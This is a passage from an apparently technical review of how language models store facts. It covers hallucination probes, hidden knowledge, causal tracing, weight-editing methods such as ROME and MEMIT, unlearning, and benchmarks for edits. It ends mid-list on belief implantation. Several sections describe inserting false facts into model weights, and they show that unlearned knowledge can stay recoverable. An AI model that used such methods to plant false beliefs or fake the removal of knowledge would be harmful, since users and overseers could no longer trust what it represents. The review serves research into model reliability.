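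The table compares probes with the best measure that uses only the model's output. The two scores in each row come from the same answers, but questions and labels differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The first three models are small, and the last two rows use a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Answers tested | Source | Best output-based AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
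| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B | *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Orgad and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Long answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.3 70B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.87 |

On short questions, neither approach is consistently better. Orgad and colleagues left agreement among samples out of their main comparison, which may overstate their probe's advantage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) included a measure of it, semantic entropy, which beat both of the paper's probes on trivia and biomedical questions with the 3-billion-parameter model. Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. In *Entropy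 Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), Villani, Deshpande and colleagues combine the average and maximum uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer into one score. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample repeatedly. The score requires the model's output probabilities, but not its activations or any labelled errors.

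For long answers, the probes clearly do best. Obeso and colleagues raised the AUC on the 70-billion-parameter model further, to 0.90, by also training small additions to the model's weights. Their probes transferred better than those of Orgad and colleagues, and did well on mathematics problems despite being trained only on factual answers. However, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

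Obeso and colleagues also ran text from one model through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the second model's own text. The second model has no access to what the first represented while writing, so much of the signal must come from the text and from the second model's knowledge of the world. The probe is still useful for catching errors, but a high score is weak evidence that the first model represented the claim as invented.

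Even the best version isn't reliable enough to run unsupervised. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported items, it catches about 70% of the unsupported ones. The labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. When the researchers made the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score rose too high, meaningfully reducing false answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also warn that their method targets invented items, whereas many errors assert a false relation between real ones, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

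### Right answers that stay hidden

If a detector flags "Sydney" as the wrong answer for Australia's capital, it may only have detected the model's uncertainty. To show a misreport, a researcher has to find the right answer, Canberra, represented inside the model.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test for this. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some method of scoring answers. Pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and then

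K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

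One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly (K = 0.375). Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right (0.625), and the probe got all eight (1.0).

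The full test used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 answers sampled for each question. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The gap averaged 40% of the external value, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

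This is the best evidence here that a model's internals hold correct answers that its output doesn't show. It is less useful for improving answers, since letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, but a real system wouldn't have that answer to add. Orgad and colleagues had earlier let a probe choose among 30 samples and saw gains of 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, mainly where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

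The size of the gap also depends on which external scores the probe is compared with. The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, and the external scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but they tested only three, with one wording per question. A better way of asking might close some of the gap.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for better ways to question models. Their method uses only the models' behaviour, so they could include much larger ones. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about the next fact. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions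 without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Failures were more common for obscure facts and for reversed questions. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club. Given a list of options, models recognised answers to reversed questions as well as answers to the others.

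So finding ordinary forgetting of this kind doesn't require reading the model's internals. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out some of the knowledge that seemed visible only inside the model. Their storage figures may be too high for facts in general, since developers probably favour Wikipedia as training data. The method also groups false belief with ignorance, because a model that has stored Sydney as Australia's capital will fail to complete the passage about Canberra, just as an ignorant model will.

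*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses an even smaller hint, the first token of the answer. For the Australian question, the researcher would supply the beginning of "Canberra" and see whether the model completes it. The hint alone might give the answer away, so as a control the researcher also supplies the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that were about equally probable beforehand. If the model completes those just as readily, its success with "Canberra" is little evidence that it knew the answer.

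### Errors that look like knowledge

False belief is the hardest cause of inaccuracy to detect from a model's internals, because the model may retrieve the answer normally. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something from training, and differ little depending on whether it is true. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. If it says that Brenda Johnston, a person absent from its training data, was born in Portland, it has no such link to draw on.

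To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the predictions moved more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama 3 8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

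Training the model to refuse had the same limit. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed. A detector could therefore do well on a test full of obscure people but miss many of the errors that users encounter.

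Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting, which defines both groups as depending on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and found the same resemblance when they disturbed the activations directly and when they compared the size of the subject's activations. An associated error is also not always a false belief, since a model may have stored Honolulu as Obama's birthplace and still say Chicago. But the results of Orgad and colleagues also support the resemblance. Their probes used the activations behind a single answer to predict whether repeated sampling would give many different answers, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

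A probe reads a model's activations, so it can't be expected to flag an error that the model learned as fact from its training data. If most of the training documents called Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would look as much like a recalled fact as "Paris" does for France. Labels from outside the model, like those Obeso and colleagues obtained by searching the web, identify which of the probe's training examples are wrong, but they don't help it detect a new error if nothing in the activations distinguishes that error from a fact.

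An internal reading may still help to explain an error that someone has already found. A researcher who knows that the correct answer is Canberra can use a probe like that of Gekhman and colleagues to score it against other answers. If Canberra scores clearly highest, the model probably misreported. If Sydney does, ignorance and false belief both remain possible. To tell these apart, the researcher could ask the question in many forms and see whether the model keeps answering Sydney and draws conclusions from it. None of these experiments sorted errors into all three causes, so it is unknown how often such a diagnosis would be right.

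## Whether finding where a fact is stored shows where to change it

Suppose that a researcher has diagnosed a false belief. A model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the researcher wants it to represent Canberra instead. Retraining the whole model would be expensive and might change much else, so a natural plan is to find the weights that hold the fact and change only those. The plan rests on a short argument:

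1. A given fact sits in particular weights.
2. Localization methods, such as causal tracing, find those weights.
3. Editing those weights will therefore change the fact more reliably, and with less damage to other facts, than editing weights elsewhere.

Locating first and steering second is common enough that Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around that order. Researchers also reason in the other direction, taking a successful edit at a chosen place as confirmation that the fact was stored there.

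### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known editing method based on this argument is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. ROME treats W, the second matrix of one MLP layer, as a key-value memory and changes only that matrix. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model's output, a researcher needs a key that represents the Space Needle, a value that represents "in Paris", and a change to W that makes it map the key to the value.

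1. Find the key. The researcher runs the model on 50 texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different short random beginning. At the last token of the name, the researcher records the vector that W is about to multiply. The average of these vectors is the key k.
2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't start treating the tower as a city. The weights stay fixed during this search.
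3. Update the matrix. A formula gives the new matrix Ŵ that maps k exactly to v and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how strongly the layer's keys point in each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The change to W is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

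### A worked example, and why related facts move

The formula also shows what happens to everything else in the layer. For any other key q, the output shifts by a share s of the edit:

Ŵq − Wq = s · (v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

For example, in a layer with two dimensions where C is the identity matrix, s depends only on the angle between the keys. The Space Needle has the key k = (1, 0). Its old value, Seattle, is (0, 1), and its new value, Paris, is (1, 0). The edit is the new value minus the old, (1, −1).

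- A fact with the key (0, 1) is at right angles to k. Its share is 0, so its output doesn't change.
- A fact with the key (0.8, 0.6) has a share of 0.8. Its output shifts by (0.8, −0.8), which is 80% of the edit.

If the second key belongs to another Seattle landmark, the model may now place that landmark in Paris too. Such accidental changes are most likely for subjects that resemble the edited one, if similar subjects have similar keys.

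A realistic C changes which facts are exposed to the edit. Suppose keys are ten times as strong along (0.8, 0.6) as at right angles to it, because ordinary text mentions such landmarks often. The share for (0.8, 0.6) then drops from 0.8 to about 0.19, but the share for (0, 1) goes from 0 to about −1.02. The formula protects common keys by letting rare ones change more. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which makes such collisions easier to avoid.

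To measure this kind of damage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert, together with rephrased prompts and prompts about related subjects. When they edited one fact at a time in GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the prompt. On related subjects, the model preferred the right answer 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100% and 96.6% on the first two tests, but the model then preferred the right answer on related subjects only 10.3% of the time.

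Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, among the middle layers that tracing had identified. They took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts many facts at once.

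The first is that MEMIT doesn't insist on storing each new value exactly. It minimises the total error over old and new facts, which gives the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the differences between the values the researcher wants and those the layer now gives. C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, the Space Needle's value would move only halfway, from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Giving the old facts less weight would move it further.

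Second, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range suggested by causal tracing. MEMIT first computes what the subject's vector should be after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 makes up the rest.

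The table gives results for GPT-J after 10,000 edits from CounterFact. The first two columns of scores show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the last shows how often the right answer is still the more probable one for related subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
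| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's scores are at chance level. Fine-tuning's scores overstate how well it worked, because the model could no longer write coherent text afterwards. With only a few edits, ROME still generalized to rephrased prompts better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

MEMIT's advantage shrinks when edits arrive one by one, as corrections to a deployed model probably would. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT this way on GPT-J, with 2,000 facts. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but MEMIT's score on related subjects fell steadily as the edits accumulated.

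*AlphaEdit* (2024) deals with interference through a stricter condition, confining the update to the null space of the keys it aims to preserve, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. Any such update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the preserved keys, so their outputs stay exactly the same. In the two-dimensional example, preserving (0, 1) doesn't restrict the edit, because the Space Needle's key is already at right angles to it. Preserving (0.8, 0.6) as well would leave no free direction, making the edit impossible. The method therefore depends on the layer having directions that the preserved facts barely use. It also protects only the keys in K₀, so an edit can still change facts whose keys are not in the researcher's sample.

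The algebra in all three methods can be used to write a fact into any MLP layer with little interference, but it doesn't determine which layer to edit. ROME and MEMIT used causal tracing to choose the layer.

### Testing the argument one fact at a time

The match that Meng and colleagues found between tracing and editing was a match between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect of each layer for each fact. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine of the model's 28 layers separately. In one example, the edit makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

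rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If the argument were right, facts that tracing locates at layer 6 should be easier to change at that layer than facts it locates elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, so once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained.

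ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, where it was much lower, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that the right layer is hard to find. There was also little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The results for rephrased prompts are more informative, because the layer explained only 27.9% of their variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added only 2.4 points. Tracing seems to provide a little information about how well an edit generalises, but far too little to guide the choice of layer.

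Because most facts may be spread so widely that any layer holds part of them, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 points. They got the same overall result with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

They also considered that knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for erasing it, which is what someone removing dangerous knowledge wants to do, than for inserting a falsehood. But when they used ROME and MEMIT to lower the probability of the right answer, tracing gave no detectable benefit. It didn't help much with strengthening a known fact either. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject, a task of no practical use that they designed to resemble tracing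 as closely as possible. Even then, it added at most 3.2 points, and choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact was still the better policy.

### Why an edit can work away from the stored fact

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems. Tracing identifies where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, but the weight change that best alters the output may be elsewhere.

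Editing one layer may change a model's answer even when the fact is stored in other layers, because every layer adds to the residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle", an edit to layer 6 can still add a vector for "Paris" that outweighs their contribution. On this account, many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one middle layer is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

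Hase and colleagues point out a gap in this account. Later layers depend on what earlier ones pass to them, so where information enters the stream ought to matter. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that swapping them freely does great damage.

The finding does not rule out every use of tracing. Tracing led researchers to focus on the last token of the subject, and editing there does work better than editing at other tokens. It is unknown whether this pattern holds for individual facts. The experiments covered only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and used only short English prompts about simple relations.

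The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where the fact is stored, is even weaker. If ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at the layer identified by tracing is weak evidence that tracing was right. A researcher who wants to confirm a fact's location by editing has to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

### Targeting the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept this criticism of causal tracing but argue that a different kind of localization does help. They start from the two-stage account of recall, in which early and middle MLP layers look up a subject's attributes and later parts of the model extract the relevant one. Because tracing measures effects on the final output, it can favour the parts that extract and format an answer. Editing those parts would block one way of retrieving the fact but leave the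 fact in the subject's vector, where a differently worded question might reach it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained only the lookup layers.

They worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and with two sets of facts, CounterFact and the sports that 1,567 athletes play. They changed the chosen weights by ordinary gradient descent rather than with ROME's formula. The training objective had one term for the facts to change, one for the facts to keep and one for general text. For comparison, they instead trained the weights that causal tracing selected, randomly chosen weights, all the MLP layers, or the whole model.

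The unlearning experiment was meant to remove a model's link between every basketball player and basketball. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, checks for side effects.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
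| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

The model trained at the locations found by causal tracing gave the right sport on only a fifth of ordinary prompts, but it picked basketball from a list 84.9% of the time, so the knowledge was clearly still there. Training the lookup layers worked much better, but it beat training the whole model by only 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test and 1.8 on MMLU.

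The multiple-choice scores also may not show that the knowledge was gone. The sports questions offered four options, so a model that knew nothing would be right about 25% of the time. The two models scored lower, at 11.0% and 19.6%, and both may have only changed their behaviour by learning to avoid the answer "basketball".

The editing experiments avoid part of this problem because different athletes got different new answers. Guo and colleagues assigned 16 or 64 athletes to a sport they don't play, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models trained at the lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models trained any other way, including whole-model training. When the researchers reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most approaches did about equally well, and training the lookup layers was only slightly better. On CounterFact,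 training the lookup layers gave the best results on multiple-choice questions. It also gave the best results on rephrased questions when the researchers made all the edits together.

Guo and colleagues also tested how easily the original facts come back. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the reassigned athletes and then asked about the other half. Models edited at the locations from causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of those facts, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. On CounterFact, the test did not distinguish between the methods because none of the edited models relearned the facts.

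Linear probes supported the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe on the early layers still identified the athlete's true sport almost every time. The probe identified it least often after edits to the lookup layers. This evidence is not fully independent, because Guo and colleagues had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers for the sports facts.

These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues also found that the location hardly mattered on prompts in the same format as the training data. When they edited 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma 7B at a suitable learning rate, the model gave the new answer at least 99.9% of the time and kept 98% to 99% of the other facts, whether they had edited the lookup layers, the traced weights or the whole model. Differences appeared only when they changed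 the question format or tried to bring the old fact back. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on prompts in the training format, which is easy to achieve by editing almost anywhere in the network.

### How much analysis the lookup method needs

Finding the lookup layers took manual work for each model and dataset. For the sports facts, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict an athlete's sport, then chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. This approach was possible only because there were just three sports to choose from.

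CounterFact has hundreds of possible answers, so the researchers needed another technique, path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection between two parts of the network. They first identified the parts that directly affect the answer and classed them as the extraction mechanism. Then they measured how much each MLP layer affects the answer through that mechanism, and kept the layers above a threshold. They also found attention heads that may contribute to the lookup in the sports task, but left them out. The localization is therefore a judgement about which parts matter most, and anyone working with a different model or kind of fact would have to make that judgement again.

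That work might be worthwhile for removing a small set of facts, but probably not for making thousands of varied corrections, especially as training the whole model comes fairly close on the unlearning test. Many users of editing methods skip localization. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without causal tracing. Skipping this step is reasonable given the results of Hase and colleagues.

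### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2026 mostly supports the doubts about tracing, although some of the evidence is limited. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a few examples in which the traced layer depends on the wording. Tracing three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave layers 16, 12 and 20. A method that edits one layer has to change the fact under every phrasing, so it can't rely on tracing to choose the layer when the result varies with the wording.

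*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that, unlike GPT models, generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in layers past those that tracing identified. Even the LLaDA result isn't enough to support the original argument, because it compares layers with one another, as Meng and colleagues did, and layers can correlate strongly even when there is no relation for individual facts.

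Some evidence also suggests that localization can help with unlearning. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of particular people from models that process both images and text. To select layers, it combines tracing with a test that transplants weights and an analysis of interference. The selected layers were important for removing one identity without disturbing others when the training used only examples of what the model should forget. Like Guo and colleagues' results, this suggests that localization is more useful when it tests what the weights contribute as well as which activations restore an answer.

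Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts that link a subject to an object, such as a tower to a city. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers favour such facts because they are easy to define and score, and that it is still unknown whether the same patterns hold for other kinds of learning. Dangerous knowledge often consists of procedures and the reasons they work. A procedure may have no single subject whose last token could serve as the key, so it would be unclear how to apply ROME's first step.

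## Correction: changing a belief or only an answer

Most of the scores in the previous section record whether an edited model prefers the new answer to the old one when it completes a short prompt. A model could pass that test if the edit had only tied a new word to a name. Suppose that a researcher edits the model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and it now answers "Canberra". If the edit changed the model's belief and not only its answer, the model should meet several criteria:

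| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Answer "Canberra" when a user asks for Australia's seat of government |
| Logical consequences | Describe Australia's capital as an inland city, which Sydney is not |
| Use in tasks | Put the marker on Canberra when it writes code for a map of capital cities |
| Resistance to challenge | Keep to "Canberra" when a user insists on Sydney without offering evidence |
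| No damage elsewhere | Still place the Opera House in Sydney, and give Wellington as New Zealand's capital |

Researchers who develop editing methods have mostly tested whether an edit holds when a question is paraphrased and whether it causes damage elsewhere. Some definitions of success are broader. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, also requires the model to correctly answer questions that depend logically on the edited fact.

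### Ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other facts that the model would then have to add, change or delete. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami), and an edit changes the object or adds one. An edit's severity is the size of its ripple effect. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome would have to change too, while giving someone a new sibling has fewer consequences.

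In one of their examples, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. Three things follow:

1. Carminowe's siblings include Prince, because the relation runs both ways.
2. The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's profession.
3. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.

Other facts should stay as they were. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, and his mother is still the same person.

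Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions of this kind, and tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most tests of its consequences. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. A baseline that states the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, got the best results.

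ROME's formula may explain why editing the weights has this problem, since it ties the new value to a key for the subject's name. A question about Carminowe's siblings contains a different name, and so a different key. The question about the record label doesn't contain Prince's name. The question about professions does contain his name, but the edit pushes the model towards "Nicholas Carminowe", which isn't a profession.

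*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) makes a similar comparison using 100 edits from RippleEdits. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.438 with the new fact in the prompt, 0.168 with AlphaEdit and 0.145 with ROME. The unedited model scored 0.152, presumably because some of the questions are about facts that should stay the same. On GPT-J, the scores were 0.396 with the prompt, 0.141 with AlphaEdit and 0.131 with ROME. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, came close to the prompt on GPT-J (0.343) but not on Qwen (0.142). The sample is small, but on both models the prompt scored much higher than AlphaEdit and ROME, which rewrite existing weights.

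Some newer methods try to edit a fact's consequences along with the fact itself. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what else should change, so it can only help with consequences that a rule covers.

### What the usual tests leave out

Even for the edited fact itself, published scores overstate how well editing works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. One question is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. They edited only answers the model had got wrong, making each edit separately on the original model. Then they scored the results twice, first as editing papers usually do and then as researchers normally score question answering. The table shows the share of edits that succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat.

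| Method | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 |

When Yang and colleagues reworded the question, the realistic scores fell to 0.411 for ROME and 0.450 for MEMIT. The new questions explain little of the gap between the two tests, because scores also fell on older datasets. On CounterFact, the average score across all methods and models dropped from 0.965 to 0.557.

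Four features of the usual test raise its scores:

- It uses the same bare question for the edit and for the test. In practice, instructions or other text often come before the question.
- It feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model begins with the wrong first name, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and checks whether "Coppola" comes next.
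- It cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began with the target answer, "April 1st", and went on to write that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.
- It scores the share of matching tokens, so a partly wrong answer still earns credit.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these features on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

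| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Instructions come before the question | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| The model continues from its own output | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| The output runs until the model stops | 0.556 | 0.529 |

Letting the model keep generating text causes the largest drop for both methods. Part of that drop may have little to do with what the model believes. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics but then repeated his name over and over, so it arguably has the fact but doesn't stop after giving it.

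Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. Llama 2 then answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly with ROME and 0.2% with MEMIT. With fine-tuning it answered 53.1% correctly, but its score on unrelated questions fell to 7.2%. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, though no method reached 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size.

MEMIT's much higher scores in the previous section came from an easier test, which made all the edits at once and checked only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. MEMIT also did better in Singh's test on GPT-J, where it kept every edit, while ROME had lost all its earlier edits by the 25th edit. But Singh counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, whatever else the model writes.

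Newer methods do less damage. With *FisherEdit* (2026), the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary writing, rose from 10.83 after 200 successive edits to 11.11 after 1,000. It rose more with AlphaEdit. This shows that the model can still predict ordinary text, but not that it draws the right conclusions from the edited facts.

### Letting an edited model reason

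Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that earlier tests underestimated how well edited models handle the consequences of an edited fact. Those tests usually require the model to complete a sentence with the final answer, without first working through the steps. An edit specifies only what should follow the edited prompt. Many settings of the weights meet that requirement but give different answers to other questions, so an edit doesn't guarantee the right answer to a two-step question.

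A model that reasons in steps can more easily answer questions that depend on an edited fact. Suppose an edit makes Canberra the model's answer for the capital of Australia, and the model already has the fact that Canberra is in the Australian Capital Territory. To say which territory contains Australia's capital, the model can use the edited fact to find the city, then the existing fact to find the territory.

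To test this, Ye and colleagues put two-step questions to edited models in an ordinary chat format. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Editing with ROME raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 6.4 to 65.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 3.4 to 55.0. Of the edited Qwen model's answers, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or did not use it at all. In about 81% of its correct answers, it worked through the steps in order.

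This is good evidence that some edits can support reasoning, at least when the question names the edited subject. But the edits had a serious side effect. When a prompt concerned the edited subject but a different relation, models edited with MEMIT ranked the inserted answer above the right one in 70% to 75% of cases. In the Australian example, the model might give "Canberra" as the country's currency. These were text completions, so the problem may be less common in chat.

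Ye and colleagues found that a high learning rate contributed to this problem. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces vectors unlike the model's normal activations. Just lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced the unwanted answers more than MEMIT-LTI did, a method that adds constraints based on research into how models recall facts.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

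Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, test for more of the criteria at once. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in its original training, and measure three parts of it:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that relate to it only indirectly.
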